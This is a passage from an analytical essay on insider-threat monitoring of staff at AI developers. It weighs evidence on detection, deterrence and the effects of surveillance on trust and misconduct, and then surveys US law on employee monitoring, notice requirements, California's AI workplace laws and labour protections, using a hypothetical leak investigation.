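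The survey leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, and theft of secrets may follow a different pattern. An auditor can find the shortfall when a bookkeeper steals $100,000, but an engineer who copies a training method leaves the original in place, so colleagues have less to notice. Logs may therefore matter more for detecting stolen secrets than stolen money. However, staff found the recorder in OpenAI's conference room during a routine check.

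The U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* examined 49 cases between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders sabotaged computer systems or attacked individuals. People outside the security staff, such as customers and supervisors, detected 71% of the incidents, usually only after something had visibly gone wrong. System logs helped to identify the culprit in 70% of cases, but they were much less useful for detecting incidents. The software of that time was primitive by today's standards, but OpenAI's search for leakers reportedly also begins after the leak is known, with a published article.

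Both studies also found warning signs. According to ACFE, 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag, and 80% of the saboteurs had earlier attracted attention for things like lateness or arguments with coworkers. But the studies looked only at the guilty, so they don't show how common these signs are among innocent employees. Suppose four of the five thieves in the invented company argue with colleagues, and so do 10% of everyone else. A security team that investigated everyone who argued would have four thieves and 500 innocent people on its list.

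### Does monitoring deter?

A company could reasonably accept a poor detection rate if monitoring deterred most would-be thieves. That deterrent effect is hard to establish, because a theft that someone decided against leaves no record.

Among the fraud victims in the ACFE survey, organisations with proactive data monitoring had median losses roughly half as large as those without it, and they detected the frauds in roughly half the time. Surprise audits and management review were associated with similar differences. However, a company that pays for monitoring probably also has competent accountants and managers who read reports, and either could explain the lower losses. Quicker detection would also reduce losses without deterring anyone. Because the survey covered only victims, it can't show whether monitoring stops people from committing fraud.

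The sabotage cases give some reason to doubt that monitoring deters insiders. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT found that 85% of the insiders had not considered how severe the consequences might be, and threats work badly on people who aren't thinking ahead. Most wanted revenge, often after losing their job. On the other hand, 76% took steps to hide their identity or actions, so they cared about getting caught. The study also could not include anyone whom the fear of detection had stopped.

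Deterrence probably works best on people with a career to lose, such as an engineer who is changing jobs and is tempted to take some files along. It should work less well on an agent whom a foreign government has trained and promised to protect. These are guesses based on how people generally respond to risk. Many established practices in personnel security also have only limited empirical support, according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), whose first author works at a university laboratory for protective security.

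Monitoring can deter staff only if they know about it, though secret monitoring can still catch people. A company can announce that it records file copying without revealing how many files set off an alarm, and this would provide most of whatever deterrent effect monitoring has.

### Reporting to regulators in confidence

Outsiders can't calculate the precision of an AI developer's monitoring without knowing how many people it flagged and how many of those were guilty. The detection rate is hard to know even from inside, because a company can't count the insiders it missed. A year without known incidents may mean that there was no theft or that it went undetected. Google recruited people to act as attackers so that it could estimate its detection rate. Other developers could do the same, but outsiders would still have to trust the results they reported.

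The proposal that Delaney and colleagues published in April 2026 would give regulators more information. Developers would report to the regulator whenever they start using a substantially riskier model internally, and otherwise every three months. A separate confidential annex on insiders would give details of vetting, access, past violations, how the company flags and reviews people whose behaviour causes concern, and tests in which someone plays a malicious insider. Companies would add totals, such as the number of people flagged in the period, as far as privacy and employment law allow.

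The annex would be confidential so that malicious insiders could not learn from it. Delaney and colleagues compare this with penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. Companies rarely publish the results of these tests. Laws in California and New York already require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to protecting against insider threats. The proposal deliberately goes further than these measures, which leave companies a lot of discretion about the details.

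Its weak point is the count of flagged staff. Delaney and colleagues treat a low count, alongside thorough vetting and strong deterrence, as evidence that a company is safe. A low count could equally come from software that misses nearly everyone. The invented company would look safer on this measure with a system that flagged nobody than with one that found four of the five thieves. A company that knew a regulator wanted a low count could also get one by raising its thresholds for flagging staff.

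The guide's questions about AI systems that watch other AI systems for sabotage cover what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. Its questions about monitoring how staff use internal models cover only whether the company logs their interactions and looks for anomalies. The same two figures would be just as useful for staff monitoring, along with how many flagged people the company investigated, cleared and found guilty. These figures don't reveal what triggers an alarm, so the argument for keeping methods secret hardly applies to them, and a regulator could publish them for all developers combined.

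## What monitoring does to trust and conduct at work

The calculations for the invented company assumed that five of its 5,000 staff are thieves whether or not it monitors them. But monitoring may change that number. It could scare one of the five into stopping, or it could make a loyal engineer resentful enough to become the sixth. Some psychologists and security researchers argue that monitoring can therefore raise the risk it is meant to lower. Their argument has three premises:

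1. Monitoring lowers employees' trust in their employer, or makes them feel less responsible for their own conduct.
2. Employees who feel this way break more rules, or leave.
3. The extra harm exceeds the harm that monitoring prevents.

A company could be right to monitor its staff even if monitoring makes some of them resentful, and some of those dishonest, as long as it prevents more theft than it provokes.

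### Seventy samples, mostly from call centres and laboratories

Two groups of psychologists have pooled the research on electronic monitoring in meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one estimate. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 independent samples. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. Both express each effect as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relationship:

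| Outcome under monitoring | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues (2020 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (16 samples) | −0.02 (11 samples) |
| Stress | +0.11 (34 samples) | +0.19 (21 samples) |
| Performance | −0.01 (32 samples) | +0.05 (37 samples) |
| Misconduct | +0.09 (11 samples) | No separate figure |

The 2020 figures come from an early version. The group's 2023 paper in Personnel Psychology, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, added samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, so the two groups agree on that point.

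These effects are small. If 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored employees were ranked together by how much they misbehave, a correlation of 0.09 would put about 54 of the monitored employees in the worse half, compared with 46 of the unmonitored ones. Siegel and colleagues' figures for stress and job satisfaction give much the same split, and the higher estimate for stress gives 58 to 42. Siegel and colleagues point out that small effects may still add up for people monitored for years.

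The misconduct figure matters most here, and it is the weakest of the four. Employees or their coworkers reported the misconduct, which ranged from surfing the web on company time to humiliating colleagues. Ten of the 11 samples came from field studies, which mostly compare workplaces as they are. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees see monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. But an employer with a theft problem is also more likely to install cameras, which would produce the same correlation.

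The results also varied widely between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimated, monitoring would be associated with less misconduct in nearly three out of ten settings.

Neither group gives a figure for trust itself, and results on the nearest measures are mixed. In the 2020 version, monitored people felt that their privacy had been invaded (a correlation of 0.34, from four samples), but they rated their employers as hardly less fair (−0.04, from ten samples). *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance* cites a 2025 study by Flatøy and Lund-Tønnesen in which employees' sense that management trusted them held up fairly well under monitoring, even though monitoring affected whether they intended to leave. Monitoring reliably makes people feel intruded on, but some of them forgive it, so it does not always destroy trust.

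Some monitored employees may leave, and an AI developer has particular reason to worry because a researcher who joins a rival still remembers its training methods. The evidence on departures is limited. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* reports that monitoring may increase staff turnover, perhaps indirectly by lowering job satisfaction, and that candidates may be less willing to accept a job at a company they know monitors heavily.

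### Who feels responsible

Monitoring could also influence conduct without affecting trust, by changing whom people hold responsible for that conduct. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues describe two studies of this idea in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), and also published the studies in an academic journal as *Stripped of agency* (2023).

The researchers first surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of whom worked under monitoring. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, work slowly on purpose, damage property and steal office equipment. Since a survey can't separate cause from effect, the researchers then ran an experiment. They gave another 200 US employees a series of tasks, told half that they would be under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who expected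 surveillance cheated more.

Monitored participants were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring weakens people's sense that their conduct is up to them. Someone who thinks honesty is the security team's job may try less hard to be honest.

Fair treatment reduced the effect. The experimenters varied how respectfully an administrator treated participants and whether participants received the promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. Thiel and colleagues still expect that monitoring will always have some effect on people's sense of responsibility.

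The experiment is the best evidence that monitoring can cause misconduct, but its conditions were very different from those at an AI developer. The article gives no cheating rates, so readers can't tell how many more people cheated because of surveillance. The participants were also doing tasks for researchers instead of their own jobs, and they had little to lose by cheating, while an engineer who copies training code risks their career and possibly prison.

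MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports the opposite result from an experiment at a telemarketing company. When the company told callers about fewer of their bad calls, which made monitoring look weaker than it was, cheating increased. A substantial number of callers still didn't cheat more.

Both results could be right. The telemarketers knew the company checked for a particular kind of cheating, and they adjusted their behaviour to the odds of being caught. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can work this way when it leads to an immediate response to a specific offence, such as a shop worker stealing on camera. They worry more about general surveillance, where people know that someone is watching but can't connect it to anything in particular. By this reasoning, an alarm that goes off when someone copies model weights should discourage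 theft, while recording every keystroke might do more to make people feel like suspects.

How managers use the records also seems to matter. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two further studies in which performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people. When supervisors used the same kind of data to help employees improve, relations stayed good and performance was better. A security team can't easily do the same, because a log of file transfers contains little that would help an engineer improve.

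### Support from the employer

There is more evidence that people who feel badly treated behave worse, whatever made them feel that way. QIC-WD's *Counterproductive Work Behavior* summarises research which found that employees who consider their employer fair and supportive commit less misconduct on average, and that those who intend to leave commit more. These findings are also correlational, and cause and effect can run both ways, since someone just warned for stealing may well start to find the company unfair.

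The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has tried to extend this finding to insider threat. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) focuses on perceived organisational support, the extent to which employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. Companies can raise it with fair pay, flexible hours, clear rules for promotion and supervisors who listen.

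Moore and colleagues began with three disgruntled insiders who had done deliberate harm, and rated each one's attitudes from public sources. All three felt unsupported by their organisation. Two were disengaged from their work, but only one got on badly with colleagues. So a security team that looks for loners could miss the other two.

Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) reports a survey of members of a group in which insider-threat specialists share information. Of about 90 organisations, 23 responded. One person in each estimated how supported its employees felt and how often they committed theft or sabotage by computer. Each extra point of support, on a five-point scale, was associated with about one point less misconduct. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 2.7 points, so the direction of the association is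 clearer than its size.

The respondents were judging other people's feelings and offences. A security officer who thinks poorly of the company may rate it badly on both, which would produce the correlation even if support had no effect on misconduct. Only five of the 23 respondents answered every question. Moore and colleagues say the result can't be generalised to other organisations.

They also built a computer simulation of a company with about 1,000 employees. When employees became dissatisfied half as often and recovered their satisfaction 50% more often, insider incidents over 20 years fell from six to three. But they assumed that only disgruntled employees attack and that a fixed share of them do so each year, so fewer disgruntled employees had to mean fewer attacks. The drop is therefore not evidence that better management prevents theft.

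None of this work tests whether monitoring makes people feel unsupported. The 2020 version of Ravid and colleagues' paper includes three samples on that question, which are too few to settle it. Their correlations averaged 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.76.

*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article by the institute's researchers, calls monitoring and other controls essential but recommends pairing each one with something that offsets its drawbacks. For example, a company that monitors staff should also give them more say over their work, and one that punishes rule violations should have a confidential grievance procedure. Investigators should look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence against them. This last measure takes almost no extra effort and would be worthwhile even if it didn't improve morale, because many of the people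 flagged by monitoring software are innocent.

### How many extra thieves it would take

Suppose monitoring stops a share s of thefts but increases the number of would-be thieves by a share g. If every theft does the same harm, monitoring backfires when

(1 + g) × (1 − s) > 1, which is the same as g > s / (1 − s)

The better the monitoring works, the more resentment a company can afford:

| Share of thefts stopped | Increase in thieves that cancels the benefit | Thieves at the invented company |
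|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | From 5 to just over 6 |
| 50% | 100% | From 5 to 10 |
| 90% | 900% | From 5 to 50 |

With a detector as good as the one at Google, the company could expect to stop roughly one theft in five. At that rate, it would be worse off than with no monitoring if the monitoring provoked two more of its 5,000 people into stealing. If it stopped nine thefts in ten, it would still be better off even if the monitoring provoked 40 people into stealing.

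No study has counted how many thieves monitoring creates, but the correlation of 0.09 for misconduct gives a rough upper guess under assumptions that favour the critics. These are that monitoring causes the whole correlation, that people's tendency to misbehave follows a bell curve, and that the five thieves are the worst 0.1%. Shifting the whole curve by the amount that 0.09 implies would be barely noticeable in the average employee, but it would raise the number of thieves from five to nine.

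If the number of thieves rose from five to nine, the company might even consider its monitoring a success. The share of alarms that were correct would rise from 8% to 14%, and the security team could report that it had caught more thieves than ever.

But stealing trade secrets probably isn't an extreme form of taking long breaks, though the calculation treats it as one. Linwei Ding wanted to start his own company, and nothing suggests that Google's logs provoked him. To a foreign agent, monitoring is just an obstacle. Monitoring more plausibly backfires in cases of sabotage and leaks by angry employees. In the U.S. Secret Service and CERT cases, most of the saboteurs wanted revenge.

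Resentment of monitoring could also make staff less willing to mention a colleague's odd behaviour. Employees' tips exposed far more of the frauds in the ACFE survey than automated monitoring did, so if staff became even slightly less willing to speak up, a company might miss more than the software found. Such a small change would be hard to notice, and no study has measured it.

The evidence so far suggests that monitoring can make people behave worse, and that weak monitoring of everyone is the kind most likely to do more harm than good. It doesn't show that monitoring in general increases serious theft.

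### Whether security monitoring is different

Most of this research is about productivity, so a security team could fairly question how well it applies to their monitoring. Siegel and colleagues note that most of the studies took place in call centres or laboratories, often with students or clerical workers. Half date from 2009 or earlier. Much of the harm seems to come from feedback and performance targets, as when call-centre software times each call and alerts workers when one takes too long. Monitoring combined with feedback had a correlation of −0.31 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.10 without it. With targets the correlation was −0.25, compared with −0.08 without them. These differences are tentative, because only two samples had feedback and two had targets. Security monitoring can involve neither, for example when file transfers are logged but nobody reads the log until an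 alarm goes off.

Ravid and colleagues' 2020 version sorts monitoring by the reason employers gave for it, which allows a more direct comparison. Monitoring for safety or administration had almost no effect on attitudes (+0.05, from three samples). Monitoring to judge performance or prevent losses made them worse (−0.20, from nine), and monitoring without any stated reason may have been worse still (−0.27, from three, with a wide margin of error). Security monitoring at an AI developer could belong in either of the first two groups. The company might say it is protecting the public from a stolen model, which is about safety, or protecting its trade secrets, which is about losses, and employees will probably decide for themselves which is true.

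Explaining monitoring can improve how staff see it, but can't make up for monitoring they consider excessive. Both versions of the paper found better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, and Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining its scope and purpose raised acceptance by about 70%. But Ethical Systems describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which the usual justifications did not make heavily monitored workplaces seem more ethical. Meta explained why it was recording keystrokes, and many of its staff still petitioned against it.

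The case for narrow monitoring is stronger. It resembles the checks on telemarketers, which discouraged a specific offence, and it gives everyone else less to resent. Even-handedness also matters, because perceived fairness reduced cheating in the experiment by Thiel and colleagues. At an AI developer, an alarm on copied weights would have to go off for the chief executive as well as for a junior engineer. A word list that mostly catches safety researchers would not be even-handed, even if nobody meant to single them out.

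Stress may be harder to avoid. Ravid and colleagues found that stress rose by a similar amount under every kind of monitoring they could compare, although the estimate for safety and administrative monitoring was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

Applying these findings to AI developers is an extrapolation, because their staff differ from call-centre workers in ways that could change the result in either direction. They may accept strict security more readily because many of them believe a stolen model would be dangerous, but they can also find another job within weeks if they dislike how their employer treats them. Recent research also covers other workplaces. *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance* cites a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues in which public employees reacted differently depending on whether they saw monitoring as controlling or as meant to develop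 their skills. No published experiment appears to have tested security monitoring on AI researchers or on people with clearances.

A large developer could run its own randomized trial. It could introduce a new monitoring system in a randomly chosen half of its teams, and in the rest six months later. During those six months, an outside firm could run anonymous surveys of both halves about trust, stress and plans to leave. Resignations would be common enough to compare between the halves, though thefts would be too rare.

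## Legal limits in the United States

A US company could run that trial without asking its staff. In most states, the company would not have to tell them either if the new system only logged which files they opened. No federal statute deals with employee monitoring as a whole. The limits come from a 1968 wiretapping law, which Congress extended to email in 1986; the National Labor Relations Act of 1935; and state laws that mostly require notice.

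Suppose an AI developer in San Francisco has 3,000 staff. A few work in New York, Connecticut and Delaware, and all have signed a monitoring policy. A newspaper reports that the company released a model despite a worrying safety test, and that the testers had two days to do two weeks' work. To find the source, the company searches everyone's email and Slack messages with a language model, which ranks one researcher as the most likely source. She manages nobody and had complained to five colleagues on Slack about both the test and the workload. She did call the reporter from her own phone.

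Leaving aside whistleblower statutes, which may protect some of what she did, these are the likely answers in December 2026:

| What the company does | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| Searches messages stored on its systems | Yes |
| Copies her messages as she sends them | Yes under federal law; doubtful in California when she writes to outsiders |
| Opens her personal email with a password saved on her work laptop | No |
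| Secretly records her talking to a colleague in a private room in California | No |
| Searches for everyone who has complained about the workload | Probably not, though enforcement is weak |
| Fires her for telling the reporter about the workload | Probably not |
| Fires her for telling the reporter about the safety test | Probably |
| Fires her solely because the software ranked her first | Usually, but not in California from 1 July 2027 |

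### Messages in transit and in storage

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 treats a message differently depending on whether it is in transit or has arrived. Intercepting a message in transit is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), which also covers the charge against Alfozan. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines intercepting as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and contents as the communication's substance or meaning. A log of who opened which file does not include the contents of any communication.

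Several federal appeals courts have held that software intercepts a message only if it captures the message during transmission. A tool that copied the researcher's messages as she sent them would meet that definition, but the leak search does not, because it reads messages that arrived days or weeks ago.

Another part of the Act makes it a crime to access stored messages without authorisation, but it exempts conduct authorised by the provider of the service. A company that runs its own email system is the provider, so it can authorise its own access. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), the insurer Nationwide had searched its server for the email of an agent it suspected of dealing with competitors. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the search was not interception, because the messages had already arrived, or unlawful access, because Nationwide ran the server.

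Slack complicates this because another company runs the servers. In *Quon v. Arch Wireless* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, held that a pager company had broken the law by giving a city the text messages of one of its police officers, even though the city paid for the service. The Supreme Court later reversed a different part of the judgment. A provider may hand over messages if the sender or a recipient agrees, so staff consent matters more for an employer that rents its message system than for one that owns its servers.

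Employers that want to capture messages in transit have three exceptions to choose from:

- Consent. One party to the communication is enough under federal law.
- Protection of the service. A provider's staff may intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property.
- Ordinary business use. This exception covers telephone equipment that a company uses in the ordinary course of its business. The appeals courts disagree about how far it extends, according to the Department of Justice's *Definition—"Electronic, Mechanical, or Other Device"*. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), one of them ruled that a supervisor who was listening to a sales employee's call had to stop once it was clear that the call was personal.

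Consent does not make an interception lawful if its purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). The researcher's lawyer could argue that the company captured her messages to retaliate against her. This argument would be difficult because courts usually look for a wrong separate from the interception. It also would not apply to the stored messages.

### What a signed policy settles

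A signed monitoring policy supplies the consent that federal law requires. It also defeats most claims for invasion of privacy, because these generally depend on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *TBG Insurance v. Superior Court* (2002), a California appeals court applied a signed policy even to a company-owned computer that an executive kept at home. Courts have generally accepted this consent even when employees could lose their jobs for refusing to sign.

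The wording still matters because a court will ask what the employee agreed to. In *Watkins*, the employee's consent to monitoring of her sales calls did not extend to every call she received.

The policy mostly does not allow a company to access employees' personal accounts. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a fitness company read a former employee's Hotmail account using login details he had left on a work computer. A federal court in New York found that this violated the rules on stored messages, despite the company's email policy. The law is less clear when monitoring software on a company laptop takes a screenshot while someone has personal email open, because the company has copied what its own computer displayed without entering the account.

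Two state cases show how much the choice of account can matter when an employee emails a lawyer. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's highest court protected emails that an employee had sent to her lawyer from a personal account, although she wrote them on a company laptop. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court refused to protect similar emails that an employee had sent from a work account after accepting a policy that ruled out privacy. A researcher who wants to ask a lawyer whether she may speak to a reporter is safer using her own account, preferably on her own phone.

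An employer can't get an employee's personal messages from Google. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) forbids public email providers to hand over the contents of stored messages, with limited exceptions. A civil subpoena is not one of those exceptions, according to EFF's *Privacy*, a legal guide from a digital rights group. The guide cites *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a case Apple lost when it tried to find out who had leaked plans for an unreleased product to news websites. An employer can still sue a suspected leaker and ask the court to make that person produce the messages.

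Some states also restrict what an employer may demand directly. The Delaware Code's *Employment Practices* bars employers from asking for the password to a personal social media account, but makes an exception for material "reasonably believed to be relevant" to a misconduct investigation. California has a similar law. A request to one employee suspected of misconduct would fit the exception much better than a demand to all 3,000 staff.

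A company can read work messages stored on its own systems, even if they are also on an employee's personal phone, but it needs the owner's permission to search the phone itself. Many policies ask for that permission in return for access to work email. The wording of the clause determines whether it covers private photographs and text messages, and relying on a vague clause is risky for the company.

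A monitoring policy that satisfies federal law can most easily violate state law when it covers recorded speech. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, and people recorded illegally there can sue for $5,000 per violation. About a dozen states have some form of this consent requirement. A company that uses an AI assistant to transcribe meetings therefore needs consent even from visitors who never signed its policy. California also requires all parties' consent before anyone reads a message in transit, so a researcher's agreement to the company's policy is not enough when people outside the company write to her.

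### Notice laws

A handful of states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring:

| State | In force | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 1998, rewritten from 1 October 2026 | Written notice of the types of monitoring and where they may occur, posted in those places | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |
| Delaware | 2001 | One notice that the employee acknowledges, or a notice on each day of use | $100 per violation |
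| New York | 7 May 2022 | Written notice on hiring, which the employee acknowledges, and a posted notice | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |
| Maine | Summer 2026 | Written notice every year and during job interviews | $500 per violation |

Maine's law also limits some kinds of surveillance, while the other three mainly require employers to give notice, according to Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* (2026). Delaware's law protects employees in that state, so it does not cover an engineer in San Francisco whose employer is only registered in Delaware.

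The company in the example gave notice when its staff signed the policy, so it has probably met most of these duties. Even without notice, it would have a defence in Connecticut, where *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) lets an employer monitor without notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law or violating its legal rights, and if monitoring may produce evidence of this. An article that describes a confidential test is good evidence that somebody broke a confidentiality agreement, but weaker evidence against any one of the 3,000 people whose messages the company searches. The rewritten law also requires employers to give people hired since October a plain statement of which prohibited activities they may monitor without notice.

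New York and Delaware exempt software that manages the type or volume of email, as long as it doesn't target a particular person and serves only to maintain or protect the computer system. The exemption covers a spam filter, but not the leak search, because its purpose is to identify a person, or a filter like Microsoft's that exists to reduce political email. The state attorney general enforces New York's law, according to the New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022), and the fine for a first offence is small.

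### California's privacy rules and new AI laws

California is the only state whose general privacy law gives employees of large private companies rights over their data. The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied in full to these employees since 1 January 2023. A company must tell staff what personal information it collects and why, and may not use the information for a purpose incompatible with the stated one. It may collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Subject to exceptions, employees can ask for a copy of their data, including inferences the company has drawn about them.

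These rules come closest in US law to limiting function creep. If the company's notice describes Slack only as a collaboration tool, using the messages to look for a reporter's source is open to challenge. The challenge is much weaker if the notice also lists security investigations, which a careful lawyer would include. The law lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches, so employees must rely on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to act on a misleading notice.

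Regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 require a company to complete a risk assessment before it uses automated processing to draw conclusions about employees' behaviour or reliability from systematic observation. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way. From 1 January 2027, a company that lets software make decisions such as dismissals without real human involvement must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, offer an opt-out. These requirements do not apply to a decision if a manager examines the evidence and has the authority to overrule the software.

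California's legislature tried to go further in 2025 and 2026, but much of what it proposed did not become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, in October 2025 because he considered its rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed three narrower bills, which the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presented as first-in-the-nation protections.

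AB 1331, a 2025 bill, now bans surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, with limited exceptions. An earlier version also covered break rooms, according to a California State Senate analysis. SB 238, another 2025 bill on surveillance tools, has stalled. Its author cancelled a hearing in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2025).

California's AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer an employee's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The ban could affect insider-threat software that reads messages for signs of resentment, like the models in Flynt's simulation that earned points for finding the disgruntled Tasha. The act also allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety". A developer might argue that this covers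 catching a disgruntled employee who steals model weights, but no court has ruled on the question.

The May 2026 version of the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) would have mattered more to the leak search. It would have barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer information about workers "engaging in activity protected by state or federal law". The legislature dropped that ban before passing the bill.

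SB 947, the new No Robo Bosses Act, applies more directly to the researcher's situation. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The definition of such a system includes software whose scores or recommendations assist a human decision, so a ranking of suspected leakers would probably count. If the company relies primarily on the ranking, a person must corroborate it, and the company must tell the researcher in writing that it relied on the ranking. On request, she can get a description of the data about her that the software used.

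The reviewer may corroborate the ranking with the same data that produced it. A reviewer who reads the researcher's Slack complaints, finds that they match the article and agrees with the software has arguably complied, although the complaints show only that the researcher was unhappy with the launch. If the reviewer can't corroborate the ranking, the company may not use it. Once the researcher shows that software played a part in the decision, the company has to prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the software. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can add damages.

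SB 947 also forbids using such software to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* describes the original bill as prohibiting systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do. The final wording appears to require adverse action as well as a prediction, so a company could still list the workers it expects to complain, as long as it didn't act against them.

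### The right to act together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It does not cover supervisors, independent contractors or managers who shape company policy. A researcher who can hire or discipline others would normally count as a supervisor, so the law excludes some of the people who know most about an AI developer's plans.

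An employer may not spy on protected activity or give staff the impression that it does. Managers may watch employees hand out leaflets at the front door, but they may not search email to find out who plans to. The five colleagues who agreed with the researcher on Slack that two days was too little time were almost certainly engaged in protected activity, because workload is a working condition.

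The company can defend its first search because it began with a leaked test result and had an obvious business reason. A second search for everyone who had mentioned the workload would be much harder to defend. A manager's remark that the company "knows who has been complaining in that channel" would also be much harder to defend, even if nobody had read the channel. But the newspaper reported both the test result and the workload, so a search for text resembling the article will find the workload complaints even if the company isn't looking for them.

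In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, issued a memo proposing a stricter test for electronic monitoring. The Board would have presumed a violation if an employer's surveillance, taken as a whole, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. Employers with a good enough business reason would still usually have had to disclose the technology. The Board never adopted the test. Her acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025, and a year later the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, reaffirmed his guidance and the withdrawal of several of Abruzzo's memos, according to Pierson-Scheinberg (2026), in *Top Five Labor Law Developments For February 2026*.

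The withdrawal left the older ban on spying in place, since a general counsel's memo only announces which cases the office will bring. But choosing cases gives the general counsel considerable power, because employees cannot sue under the Act themselves and nobody can review a decision not to prosecute, as The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) points out.

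### Company email and work rules

The National Labor Relations Board has reversed its position on company email twice since 2014. That year, in *Purple Communications*, it ruled that employees who already used the company's email for work could generally also use it for protected discussions outside working time. In *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), it restored employers' right to restrict their systems to business use, unless employees have no other reasonable way to communicate. The Board under President Biden left that decision in place, and the present majority has little reason to change it.

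Even under *Caesars*, an employer may not single out protected messages. A company could ban all personal email, or all emails to more than 50 people, but it could not let staff advertise concert tickets while blocking the word "union". Amazon's planned word list would therefore have been hard to defend. Microsoft's filter is a closer case, because opposition to a customer's military operations is not in itself a complaint about working conditions, although an email about discrimination against Palestinian employees would be.

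Under *Stericycle* (2023), a work rule is presumptively unlawful if an economically dependent employee could reasonably read it as restricting protected activity. The employer must then show that a narrower rule would not serve a legitimate and substantial interest. Carey is seeking to overturn this decision, according to Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB*. Since August 2026, Republicans have had the three votes that the Board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent, but The Legal 500 noted in November that Biden-era precedents remain binding until the Board replaces them.

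A flat ban on talking to reporters would probably be unlawful under both *Stericycle* and the more lenient approach it replaced. In *LA Specialty Produce* (2019), decided under the earlier approach, the Board let employers restrict who speaks on the company's behalf but did not let them forbid employees to discuss their own working conditions with the press. A sensible rule would therefore protect named categories of secrets, such as model weights and unreleased test results, and state that staff may talk to anyone about pay and hours. Carey has told regional offices to settle quickly where an employer has an unlawful rule but has not enforced it, so such a rule may remain in an employer's written policies for some time.

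### When a safety concern is a working condition

Labour law protects a researcher's complaint about workload much better than a complaint about the model. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board found that they were not protected because they had acted out of concern for the residents rather than over their own working conditions. By the same reasoning, a researcher's warning that a model could help someone attack a power grid may not be protected, because it concerns the public.

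The result changes if the danger affects the staff. Researchers who object to handling dangerous pathogens without proper equipment are raising a concern about their own safety, and those who say they must sign off on tests they had no time to run are raising one about their workload and perhaps their professional responsibility. The researcher's best argument is that the rushed schedule and the missed danger were part of the same problem. The Board does not appear to have considered such an argument from AI researchers, and its present members are unlikely to be receptive to it.

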